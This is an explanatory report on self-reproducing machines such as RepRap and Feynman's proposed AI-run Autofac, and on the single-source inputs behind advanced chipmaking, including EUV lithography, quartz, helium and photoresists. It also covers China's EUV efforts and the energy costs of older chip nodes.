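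The lever removes only errors that are spread evenly. In 1810 an instrument maker examined two shorter screws under microscopes, one made by Maudslay and the other by a friend. The screws had matched perfectly side by side, but he found that they were full of local errors, and both men went back to work. Nearly a century later, Armstrong Whitworth in Manchester built a lathe specifically for correcting lead screws. It survives in the Science Museum Group collection as *Lead screw correcting lathe and accessories by Armstrong Whitworth and Co*.

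A computer-controlled machine can store its lead screw's errors and compensate for them. Doug Fortune suggested in *Lead screws*, a post to a machinists' mailing list, that this might give reasonable accuracy even with threaded rod from a hardware shop. The loop would then need fewer good screws but more electronics, and it would still need something accurate to measure the errors with.

### Three small toolkits

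Gingery, in *Build Your Own Metal Working Shop From Scrap*, shows how little a skilled person needs to start with. The first of its seven projects is a charcoal furnace for melting scrap aluminium, which the builder pours into sand moulds. The builder finishes the first castings by hand to make a lathe that takes work about 18 centimetres across and 30 long. The builder then uses the lathe to help make a shaper (which planes metal flat), a milling machine and a drill press, and soon the machines do much of the work on their own parts. But the builder still buys bolts and other common hardware, and does all the handling, measuring and thinking.

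Open Source Ecology, an American project, has a longer list, the Global Village Construction Set, of fifty machines with free designs, including a tractor, an induction furnace, a wire mill and an industrial robot. An industrial base without people could drop several of them, such as the bread oven and the milking machine, but it would have to add a chip factory. *OSE Current Status* reports that the project prototyped 18 of the fifty in its first ten years, to April 2018. At that pace the full set would take about 28 years, though the project plans to finish by the end of 2028. The machines are mostly familiar, so the slow progress shows how much engineering even a simple toolkit requires from a small group.

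RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that builds parts from melted plastic, is the only one of the three whose closure has been measured. Adrian Bowyer of Bath University started the project in 2004. The team chose printing over machining partly because printing takes very little force (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011, *RepRap*). A milling machine needs a massive base to resist the cutting forces, and a small machine would have difficulty making that base. In May 2008 a RepRap assembled from another RepRap's printed parts made a part of its own, a belt tensioner, in about 20 minutes.

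The usual count, which leaves out nuts, bolts and washers, is that RepRap prints 48 per cent of its own parts. Those fasteners make up 73 per cent of all the parts, and including them lowers the share to 13 per cent. The count comes from Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (2009), which also projected how far the share could rise.

| Version of the printer | Share of parts printed |
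|---|---|
| As built, counting fasteners | 13% |
| As built, without fasteners | 48% |
| With plain bearings instead of ball bearings, without fasteners | 57% |
| Redesigned to print more of itself (projected) | 67% |
| With three more print heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic (projected) | 94% |

The RepRap project's website later gave a figure of 70 per cent. Sells expected that the motors, cables, heating element and some of the electronics would still have to be bought until the far future. The frame's steel rods also come from outside.

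None of these percentages includes labour. The printer makes a kit, and people put it together. Jones and colleagues compare this to bees helping flowers reproduce in return for nectar. The copies were as accurate as the originals, but only because people adjusted them with callipers, which the printer cannot make. By 2010 there were about 4,500 RepRaps and related printers worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them had parts made by another RepRap.

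### A workshop in a one-metre shed

Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, posted on LessWrong in August 2024, proposes the Autofac, a metal shed about a metre on each side that weighs 50 kilograms. An AI in a distant data centre controls the small machine tools and robot arms that fill it. Someone feeds in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts at one end. The Autofac builds a second shed against its other end and fills it with a copy of itself, leaving a can of scrap and used oil.

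| Job | Equipment |
|---|---|
| Handling and assembly | A 30-centimetre robot with two arms and a mobile base, an arbor press, precision hand tools |
| Cutting | Computer-controlled mill and lathe, a hand-turned rotary axis for gears |
| Hardening and sharpening | Heat-treating oven, tool grinder |
| Special parts | Attachments for grinding ball bearings, winding motors and rolling threads |
| Wire and sheet | Wire-drawing machine, sheet-rolling machine |

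The materials an Autofac needs are, by weight, 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation, paint and all the electronics. For 50 kilograms, that is 46 kilograms of steel, three of lubricant and cutting fluid, and one of the rest. Feynman got these proportions by scaling down the American economy's use of materials, not from a parts list. Feynman calls the last kilogram the "starter pack" and says it contains everything except steel, but everything except steel would include the three kilograms of lubricant and cutting fluid.

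The estimate of how long a copy takes begins with an ordinary machine shop. Feynman took the price of its machines, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as wages. That came to about a year of one machinist's work, and a professional machinist gave a similar figure. The Autofac is a fifth of the size, which Feynman expects to make it five times as fast. It also works round the clock, for another factor of four, but its hands are clumsier, which doubles the time:

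1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks

The arithmetic is correct, and the factor of four is slightly cautious, since a week has 168 hours and a machinist works about 40 of them. The other factors are much less certain. If the robot took ten times as long as a person instead of twice as long, a copy would take 26 weeks. A smaller shop speeds up only the work that depends on size. Working out why a part came out wrong takes just as long, and if half the work is of this kind, a copy takes about 16 weeks. The prices are also those of specialised factories, which can make bearings and motors with much less labour than a general workshop. Feynman includes a few specialised tools for this reason, but concedes that five weeks may still be too short.

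### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

If every dimension shrinks to a fifth and the cutting tool moves at the same speed, each part has 1/125 as much metal to cut away. The cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so the tool removes metal at 1/25 of the old rate and the job takes a fifth of the time. The robot's arms also have a fifth as far to move. The cutting forces fall to 1/25, as does the cross-section of the frame that resists them, so the frame bends by the same fraction of its size.

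A full-sized shop with a robot machinist would weigh 6,250 kilograms and need about 25 weeks to copy itself. After a year, one shop would become four, weighing 25 tonnes, while one Autofac would become about a thousand, weighing 50 tonnes. After two years, the shops would weigh 100 tonnes and the Autofacs 50,000 tonnes. Feynman argues that an Autofac could therefore be quite inefficient and still be the better choice.

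At one-fifth scale, a gap of 0.02 millimetres between two parts becomes 0.004 millimetres, so the robot has to measure five times more finely. Feynman stopped at one metre because anything much smaller would need watchmakers' techniques.

As a machine shrinks, its electric motors weaken faster than the rest of it. A motor's force depends on the current in its wire and the wire's length. At a fifth of the size, the wire can carry about 1/25 of the current and is a fifth as long, so the force falls to 1/125, but cutting still needs 1/25 of the original force. Small motors cool better, so they can take somewhat more current, but they still have to be larger in proportion to the machine. Ovens also have to be proportionally larger, because small ones, like small batches of steel, lose heat quickly and need relatively thick insulation. Feynman expects the extra size to matter little, since motors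 and ovens are a small part of the shop.

The steel mill is a bigger problem. Feynman guessed that the smallest practical batch was a cubic metre. Five batches of that size a day would supply about 15,000 Autofacs with new material every month. A small group of Autofacs would leave such a mill idle most of the time, or use a less efficient one.

Power may limit growth even more. An Autofac uses three kilowatts continuously, or about 26,000 kWh a year, which is what 65 square metres of solar panels generate in a sunny place. Making those panels takes about 8,000 kWh, roughly three times what the Autofac uses to build a copy of itself. Even if all of the panels' output went into making more panels, the panel area would double only about every eleven weeks, too slowly for machines that double every five weeks.

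Feynman planned to use wind instead, believing that a windmill's output rises with the fifth power of its height. A reader calculated that the exponent is about 2.4, while the material needed rises with roughly the cube of the height, so large turbines mainly save labour. Feynman accepted the correction.

### The starter pack and its critics

Several readers thought that *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* underestimated the starter pack. One suggested measuring it by price or by the number of workers behind it, since steel is cheap because it is easy to work with. Feynman agreed that the other parts were worth far more per kilogram, and had never proposed that an Autofac should make its own processors, cameras or motor controllers. Feynman planned instead to make the pack cheaper. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years, which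 would take a million tonnes of starter packs from the rest of the world's industry. That industry would also supply the data centre that runs the AI, which is not included in the 50 kilograms.

A reader who had worked in automated machining argued that being able to make almost any metal part would not make an industrial base self-sufficient. Drawing wire, for example, requires hard dies that are difficult to make on a mill or a lathe. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, lubricants need a chemical industry, and each new plant needs its own equipment. The reader estimated that designing the metalworking stage alone would take 100 to 1,000 person-years of work by excellent engineers, and expected the remaining design work to wait until AI could do engineering.

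Modern shops cut steel with carbide tips, which wear out and are expensive to replace. Feynman's Autofac would instead make its cutting tools from soft steel and then harden them. When they wore down, it would soften them, cut a new edge and harden them again. Readers replied that the best tool steels contain uncommon metals and that simpler ones wear faster, but a slow tool that the shop can make may be better for closure than a fast one it has to import. Feynman thought that about six alloys and four sizes of screw would be enough.

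The machining engineer also suggested shrinking the starter pack by using pressurised oil to move most of the machines' parts and support their shafts. This could replace many small motors, gears and ball bearings, along with the electronics that control them. One large pump could serve several machines. The machines would waste more energy but be easier to make.

Another reader thought the seed should be much bigger. A one-metre cube suits a rocket, but container ships can reach Baffin Island, so the seed could be a network of factories a thousand times the size, with its own lubricant plant and better alloys. Feynman replied that small machines multiply faster. That argument is strong while starter packs keep arriving, but a base with no suppliers must also make what the packs contain, and a larger seed looks more promising for that.

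The machining engineer also doubted that a shop could run without people. A former employer had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate production, and its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more. But workers still changed the cutting tips once or twice a shift, then spent up to an hour getting the dimensions right again. They also cleared away tangled metal shavings, sometimes every 15 minutes. Even so, the automated machines were more productive than manual ones.

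Feynman expected robot arms to manage these jobs and thought each software fault would need fixing only once. When an Autofac met a problem it could not solve, it would ask a person, and every other Autofac would learn from the answer. If the number of machines doubles every five weeks, each machine's requests for help must halve in the same time to keep the total constant. Feynman called this "a hope and only a hope", but thought AI below human level could run something like the Autofac.

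### Working machines in 2025 and 2026

Several companies now automate parts of what an Autofac would have to do. Fortune (2025) describes software from the London startup CloudNC that writes the instructions for a computer-controlled cutting machine. For one part, the software took seven minutes and a machinist spent another 15 refining the result. The same work previously took 90 minutes. The software does not load the metal or change the tools.

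Mobility Engineering's *How Machina Labs is Reshaping Defense Manufacturing with AI-Driven 7-Axis Robotics* (2026) describes Machina Labs, a Californian company whose machine, the size of a shipping container, shapes, trims, scans and heat-treats sheet metal. Ordinary presses need a pair of dies for each shape, but Machina's robots press the sheet into shape bit by bit. The company's co-founder told Mobility Engineering that it can therefore switch from car parts to aircraft parts by changing the software. An industrial base that used this method would need to make far fewer dies.

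The startup AutoFAB has aims closer to those of the Autofac. It is developing a cell with a 3D printer and two robot arms that would print parts, install electronics and assemble finished products, including robots. The cell is still a prototype that people set up and supervise, and the company lists its first complete product as in progress. If the cell works, it could take over the assembly that RepRap left to people, but the electronics would still come from elsewhere.

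## Advanced chips and their single-source inputs

RepRap, the Autofac and AutoFAB's cell all depend on electronics from elsewhere. An industrial base with no outside suppliers would have to make its own, and AI accelerators come from the most advanced part of the chip industry. One of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, has two large chips with 208 billion transistors in total, alongside eight stacks of memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all AI accelerators.

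### A thousand steps

A fab builds a chip in layers, printing the pattern of each with light. Before the printing, a machine usually deposits a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor, sometimes a single layer of atoms at a time. Afterwards, an etching machine uses electrically charged gas to cut away whatever the light-sensitive photoresist leaves exposed. To make the transistors, the fab also dopes the silicon, firing in atoms such as boron or phosphorus to change how well it conducts. Polishing, cleaning and measurement come between these steps. An advanced chip has roughly 80 patterned layers and takes more than 1,000 steps over about three months.

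Memory chips come from separate fabs. The manufacturer grinds the finished chips to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, stacks 8 to 16 of them, and connects them through thousands of copper-filled holes. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks and the processor chips side by side on a sheet of very fine wiring, and fixes the sheet to a small layered board.

Making an advanced chip takes so many steps that each one has to work almost every time. If every step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the chip, only 37 per cent of chips survive 1,000 steps. At 99.99 per cent, 90 per cent survive. Plants test parts before combining them for the same reason. If each memory chip in a stack of twelve has a 99 per cent chance of working once bonded, 89 per cent of stacks work. Without testing, only 38 per cent of accelerators that use eight stacks would get eight good ones.

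Large chips also suffer more from defects. If defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that escape them all is e^(−DA):

| Defects per square centimetre | Good chips, 1 cm² each | Good chips, 8 cm² each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% |

An accelerator's main chips are about 8 square centimetres each, so they are more likely to contain a defect than smaller phone chips. Designers reduce the losses by including spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, but a fab that could make good phone chips might still make almost no usable accelerators.

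### Why a part per trillion matters

Fabs try to keep iron on a wafer below about ten billion atoms per square centimetre, or one for every 70,000 silicon atoms at the surface. More iron can let current leak through the transistors' thin insulation. Water with one part per trillion of iron contains about ten billion iron atoms per millilitre, and each square centimetre of the wafer is exposed to several millilitres in a single rinse. Only a little of the iron sticks, but the wafer goes through a hundred or more cleaning steps. Water with one part per billion of iron, still extremely pure by most standards, would carry a thousand times as much.

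Contamination can also be hard to notice in time. In early 2019 TSMC used a batch of photoresist that contained an unwanted polymer. It had to scrap so many wafers that it expected to lose about $550 million in sales that quarter. A base that made its own chemicals would therefore need instruments that can detect a few atoms in a trillion, and pure reference samples for those instruments.

### Printing with droplets of tin

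The finest layers need EUV lithography, and only ASML makes the machines. According to ASML, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off 13.5-nanometre light. This happens 50,000 times a second. The machines that print coarser layers use 193-nanometre light.

The German company Trumpf makes the laser. According to Trumpf's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*, the laser amplifies a pulse of only a few watts. The output reaches 30 kilowatts, according to the trade fair website World of Photonics.

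Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects about 70 per cent of the light. After eleven reflections, about 2 per cent (0.7¹¹) is left for the wafer. The mirrors must be so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. As with Maudslay's lead screws, the makers get this accuracy by measuring errors and correcting them, but for the mirrors both steps require specialised machines.

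Zeiss, also German, is the only supplier of these mirrors. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, warns that if Zeiss stopped production for long, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". It says EUV parts are so complex and unusual that having several suppliers is often "economically impractical". It also says that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually cannot come from other industries.

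Canon and Nikon, ASML's Japanese rivals, failed to make EUV profitable. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* recounts that ASML spent well over a decade on costly development before chipmakers used its EUV machines commercially in 2019, and that TSMC, Intel and Samsung had to invest in ASML to keep the work going. ASML now sells roughly fifty of the machines a year, and a second company would have to spend as heavily for a share of those sales.

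### Other inputs with very few makers

The shares below are approximate. Some are industry estimates, and they change from year to year.

| Input | Main makers | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Blank EUV masks | Hoya and AGC (Japan) | Nearly all |
| Inspection of masks with EUV light | Lasertec (Japan) | Nearly all |
| Advanced photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) | About 90% |
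| Quartz for crystal-pulling crucibles | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, at Spruce Pine (United States) | 70 to 90% |
| Packaging film | Ajinomoto (Japan) | More than 95% |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan) | About 90% |
| Purest hydrofluoric acid | Stella Chemifa and Morita (Japan) | Most, before 2019 |
| Stacked memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all |

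A mask is the plate that holds the pattern for one layer of a chip. An EUV mask starts as a blank of glass that barely expands when heated, covered with the same kind of mirror coating as the optics. The lithography machine copies the mask's pattern onto every chip, so a pit one or two nanometres deep beneath the coating can ruin them all. Inspection with ordinary light can miss such a pit, so Lasertec's inspection machines use EUV light, and each needs its own small EUV source. Only a handful of customers buy these machines.

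Modern photoresists work by a chain reaction. Light releases an acid in the resist, and when the fab warms the wafer, each acid molecule changes many of the surrounding polymer molecules so that they wash away. If the acid spreads too far, the edges of the pattern blur. The manufacturer has to balance the acid, the polymer and the additives that limit the spread, then produce the same mixture every time. The fab tunes its process to one resist, so changing suppliers can take a year or more of testing. Chinese firms supply less than 1 per cent of even the resists for older machines, according to the AI Futures Project, and have barely begun research on resists for EUV.

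Spruce Pine is a small town in North Carolina with unusually pure quartz. Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, and over the days it takes to pull a silicon crystal, the molten silicon dissolves the surface of its quartz crucible. Any metal in the quartz can then end up in the wafers. Most quartz contains metals inside its crystals, where washing with acid cannot reach them.

Ajinomoto sells the resin film that separates the layers of copper wiring in the board under the chip. Glass cloth stiffens the board's core. Ordinary glass expands more than silicon when an accelerator heats up, which can bend the board and break connections. Nittobo makes a glass that expands less, but it needs a hotter furnace and is hard to draw into fine threads without bubbles. The film and the cloth cost little compared with the chips they support, and a faulty batch can destroy many chips, so buyers have had little reason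 to try a cheaper rival.

Hydrofluoric acid removes silicon oxide from wafers. The chemistry for making it is old, but it is hard to purify the acid repeatedly and then store and move it without contaminating it with metal from a tank, valve or pipe. Stacked memory poses several difficulties at once, because the maker needs an advanced memory fab and must also thin, align and bond the chips with few failures.

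Chipmakers also need helium. It conducts heat well and reacts with nothing, so fabs pass it behind wafers to cool them during etching. Radioactive decay produces it underground, where it collects in some natural gas fields. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) lists the United States, Qatar and Russia as the largest producers.

### Why there is only one supplier

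Some inputs, most clearly quartz and helium, come from rare deposits, and a base in the wrong place might have neither. Others, such as EUV mirrors and photoresists, depend on know-how that took decades to build up. For mask inspection and packaging film, the market is too small to support a second supplier. These reasons often overlap. EUV machines, for example, are very hard to make and have very few buyers.

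A rare deposit is the only natural reason for an input to have a single source, and a more expensive process may be able to replace the deposit. Companies already make synthetic quartz by burning purified silicon compounds, and it is purer than natural quartz. Lenses, masks and optical fibres are made from similar material, and some crucibles have a synthetic inner layer. Natural quartz remains in use because synthetic quartz costs several times as much. A base must purify silicon anyway, so it would already have most of the chemistry needed to make synthetic quartz.

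Helium is harder to replace but is also present in air, at about five parts per million. A plant would have to process roughly 190,000 cubic metres of air to extract one cubic metre of helium. Extracting it this way makes no commercial sense while gas wells supply helium, but the same plant would produce the nitrogen, oxygen, argon and neon that a fab uses. Fabs could also capture and reuse much of the helium they now release.

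An industrial base that didn't need to make a profit could produce inputs with only a small market, but it would still have to do the work of making them. One mask-inspection machine might serve the whole base for years, but replacing it would require its optics, light source and software, and a place to assemble them. Know-how could be harder to replace than machines or materials, because stockpiled materials are of no use without the knowledge to use them.

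### When supplies failed

Until 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, purified about half the neon that chipmakers used, mostly in the lasers of older lithography machines. Both stopped production after Russia invaded. Prices rose many times over, but chipmakers used their stocks, recycled gas and bought from other countries, and no large fab is known to have stopped for lack of neon. Neon comes from the air, and Ukraine had become the main supplier because large Soviet-era steelworks already separated air to get oxygen.

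A more direct test of know-how came in July 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exports of hydrogen fluoride, some photoresists and a display material to South Korea. The Korean company Soulbrain was making very pure hydrofluoric acid within about six months. Photoresists took longer, and an EUV resist from Dongjin Semichem, another Korean company, passed Samsung's tests in late 2021. Meanwhile, Japan still licensed some shipments, and Korean firms found other sources, including a Belgian plant with a Japanese parent. Korea therefore never had to rely solely on its own resists, and its new suppliers could hire experienced chemists.

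Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine in September 2024 and stopped production at both quartz companies. Sibelco was producing again in about two weeks, and wafer makers had enough stock to cover the gap. This shows that stocks work for short interruptions, but the shutdown was too brief to test whether synthetic quartz could replace the mined quartz.

The helium shortage of 2026 has lasted much longer. The war that closed the Strait of Hormuz also cut off Qatar's helium, about 30 per cent of world supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Taiwan was especially exposed. It bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). Russia and China restricted their exports, and the Japanese supplier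 Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices by more than 30 per cent on average in July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

By that month the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. A physicist quoted by Marketplace estimated that neon, which could replace helium in some uses, might cost 10,000 times as much. For an industrial base that got its gases from air, neon would be easier to collect than helium, since air contains over three times as much of it.

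Demand alone has caused other shortages. Nittobo's glass cloth ran short in 2025 as accelerators grew larger and more numerous, and phone and PC makers have had to compete with AI companies for memory. The suppliers of glass cloth and memory know how to produce more but need time to add capacity.

People solved or worked around most of these problems, often through phone calls, contracts and redesigned processes, but the helium shortage had not ended by November 2026. These cases are good evidence that most single-source inputs can be replaced, though they show less about how quickly machines could find the replacements.

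### China's attempt to copy EUV

The most demanding test is under way in China, which cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarises a December 2025 Reuters report that a secret project had built a prototype early that year. According to Reuters's sources, former ASML engineers worked on it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The main obstacle was obtaining optics as precise as Zeiss's.

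In October 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of the components were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as just over 15 watts, against roughly 500 for ASML's. Langdao Silex expects to commercialise it in another three to five years. South Korean experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years.

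China is further along with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that a state-owned company in Shanghai began producing an advanced type in July, with about five planned for 2026 and twenty for 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130. The optics are still a problem, because China's flagship DUV machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

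The AI Futures Project used two methods based on ASML's history to forecast when Chinese EUV machines would be in large-scale commercial use. One method uses the 23 years the industry took to get from an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's first 5-nanometre chips in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, and adding it to 2021, when serious work began, gives 2044. The other method treats China's 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years from commercial 5-nanometre production, and gives 2037 to 2039.

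These forecasts rest on a single example. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked. For instance, ASML tried xenon before settling on tin, and China can go straight to tin. China can also recruit ASML's people, steal its secrets and use much better AI than ASML had. But China's suppliers have less experience, and its chipmakers prefer to buy ASML's machines when they can.

A self-sufficient base also would not need a machine good enough for commercial use. One of ASML's machines can expose about 230 wafers an hour. If output fell in proportion to the light, a machine with a 15-watt source would expose about seven. With twenty EUV layers per wafer, that is about eight finished wafers a day. Each wafer holds around sixty large chips, so if 45 per cent worked and each accelerator took two, the machine could supply nearly 40,000 accelerators a year. That would maintain a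 fleet of almost 200,000 with a five-year life. But this assumes that the machine runs without a break and that the mirrors, masks and resist are as good as those ASML's customers have. China lacks mirrors, masks and resist of that quality.

### If every chip worker vanished

The sources in the Reuters report thought the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers. Much of what such people know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. In a 2021 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, seven experts judged skilled people about as important to China's chip-equipment industry as investment, blueprints and access to existing machines combined. The sample is small, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, provides further evidence. It advanced quickly after hiring Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and a team of engineers.

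In conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each have specific knowledge, such as which settings prevent a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra has two answers. One is that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. The other is that AI may become good enough at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

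Lee's example applies most strongly to an AI that takes over suddenly, with no experience of the work, and less to one that has run fabs alongside people for years. Fabs already record enormous amounts of data from their machines, which can show what setting a worker chose even if not why. Copying can also work without full understanding. Under Intel's long-standing "Copy Exactly!" policy, new fabs reproduced the details of a successful one because engineers could not be sure which details mattered. But Intel's engineers had a working fab to copy and colleagues to ask. A recorded setting may also stop being right when a machine ages or a chemical changes.

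If AI had to wait for finished chips to learn from each trial, it could make only about forty successive attempts in ten years, at three months per batch. Engineers learn faster by testing single steps on spare wafers and running many variations at once, and AI could analyse each result more thoroughly. The AI Futures Project expects simulation and automated laboratories to help with lithography, but also expects physical experiments to remain a bottleneck. Whether ten years is enough therefore depends on how many faults show up only in the finished chip.

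Lee also questions the incentive to train AI on the work. Fabs have probably automated most of their routine tasks, so replacing the remaining staff might save wages without producing many more chips. The interviewer, Clara Collier, sees a shortage of trained people as a bottleneck to expanding chip production, and Cotra replies to Lee that demand for AI chips is outgrowing TSMC's capacity. These are good reasons to expect AI companies to automate fabs, but they are less convincing for a firm that weaves glass cloth or purifies quartz, where the gain is much smaller. When Collier raises the problem of such upstream suppliers, Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would probably take over their work without special training for each plant. Cotra's forecast for the whole supply chain therefore depends more than the forecast for fabs on AI that can learn an unfamiliar trade.

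## Making do with simpler chips

An industrial base could make older kinds of chip instead of copying ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors. Older chips have a much shorter supply chain, but they use more energy for each calculation and fit fewer transistors on each wafer. The base would therefore need more chips, buildings and power to run the same AI.

### What each step back removes

| Step back | Finest node | No longer needed | Still needed |
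|---|---|---|---|
| No EUV | About 7 nm | Tin-droplet light source, EUV mirrors, masks and mask inspection | Immersion lithography, repeated patterning |
| No immersion | About 65 nm | Water system under the lens, the largest lenses, most repeated patterning | 193-nanometre lasers, large lenses |
| No lithography lasers | About 350 nm | The lasers and their neon and fluorine | Mercury lamps, good glass lenses |
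| Laboratory printing | 1,000 nm (one micrometre) or more | Large projection machines, wafer polishing between layers | Pure silicon, furnaces, vacuum pumps, acids |

Immersion lithography fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which lets the lens focus finer lines. Chipmakers worked without it until the mid-2000s. Each step back to an older process also relaxes the limits on dust, because a speck that would break a 20-nanometre wire does little damage to one 50 times as wide.

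### How much computing a worker needs

How old the base's chip technology can be depends on how much computing its AI needs. Binder's growth estimates assume that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or one petaFLOP/s, based on Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and Carlsmith thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 calculations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

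Carlsmith estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that matching the human brain's performance on tasks would take more than 10²¹ floating-point operations per second. This estimate assumes the right software, and a better design than the brain's might need much less computing power.

AI models have become far more efficient since 2020. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* reports Epoch AI's finding that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about 500-fold in the six years since Carlsmith's report. But this rate mainly describes the computing needed to train a model to a given standard, so it would be wrong to divide Carlsmith's figure by 500.

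The computing that models use when they run gives a more direct check. A model does about two calculations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). GPT-3, released in 2020, used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a much more capable Chinese model from 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. At 100 tokens a second, it does about 7 × 10¹² calculations a second, less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure of one petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵). A robot's AI would also have to process video and react quickly, which could take much more computing. Even so, Carlsmith's figure now looks generous.

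Binder's eight-accelerator server delivers 30 petaFLOP/s and uses 12 kilowatts (kW), or 0.4 kW per petaFLOP/s. A million brain-sized AIs would therefore need 0.4 gigawatts (GW), about as much as one medium-sized power station supplies. With chips 30 times less efficient, they would need 12 GW. Supplying that in a sunny place would take about 260 square kilometres of solar panels instead of nine. Working day and night, the million AIs could replace about four million full-time workers.

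The power needed depends more on where the true value falls in Carlsmith's range than on the choice of chip. A million AIs could need from 4 MW to 40 GW with modern chips, and from 120 MW to 1,200 GW with the less efficient ones. Binder's figure of 30 petaFLOP/s also seems to include calculations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. Figures from the research group Epoch AI for the same accelerator, Nvidia's H100, imply about 16 petaFLOP/s for eight of them, which would nearly double the power needed.

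### Energy and silicon at each node

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang et al., 2017) compared process nodes from 250 to 16 nanometres to find out when a data centre should use older chips. Energy per operation fell 152-fold across that range, with most of the gain at the older nodes. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to the square of the voltage, and each new node lowered the voltage until about 90 nanometres, after which it barely fell. Going back from 16 to 65 nanometres therefore multiplies the energy per operation by about 6, while going from 65 to 250 multiplies it by another 24.

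The table extends these figures to newer nodes using *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of older chips. It sets the 5-nanometre generation, which includes the H100, at 1. The last row is an extrapolation that assumes a 5-volt supply.

| Node | Energy per operation | Area per transistor | Power for a million AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 1 | 1 | 0.4 GW |
| 7 nm | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 GW |
| 16 nm | 3 | 5 | 1.2 GW |
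| 28 nm | 7 | 17 | 2.7 GW |
| 65 nm | 19 | 90 | 8 GW |
| 90 nm | 26 | 180 | 11 GW |
| 130 nm | 55 | 370 | 22 GW |
| 250 nm | 460 | 1,400 | 180 GW |
| 1,000 nm | 7,000 | 22,000 | 3,000 GW |

The last figure is close to the world's entire electricity supply.

These ratios are rough. The table implies that a transistor's area shrinks about 200-fold from 130 to 7 nanometres. Sarangi and Baas (2021), in *DeepScaleTool*, estimate 755-fold from Intel's published data, and an earlier method that they criticise gives 110-fold.

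By this table, chips 30 times less efficient than the H100 would be slightly worse than those of the 90-nanometre generation. Khazraee and colleagues' designs for complete deep-learning servers would reach the same penalty at a newer node, between 28 and 40 nanometres. They use 2.7 watts per trillion operations a second at 16 nanometres, 7.4 at 28 and 19.6 at 40, while Binder's server uses 0.4. Part of the gap arises because the designs use 16-bit numbers, while Binder's figure assumes 8-bit ones. The 40-nanometre version also runs at an unusually high voltage to keep up its speed, and a slower chip would waste less power.

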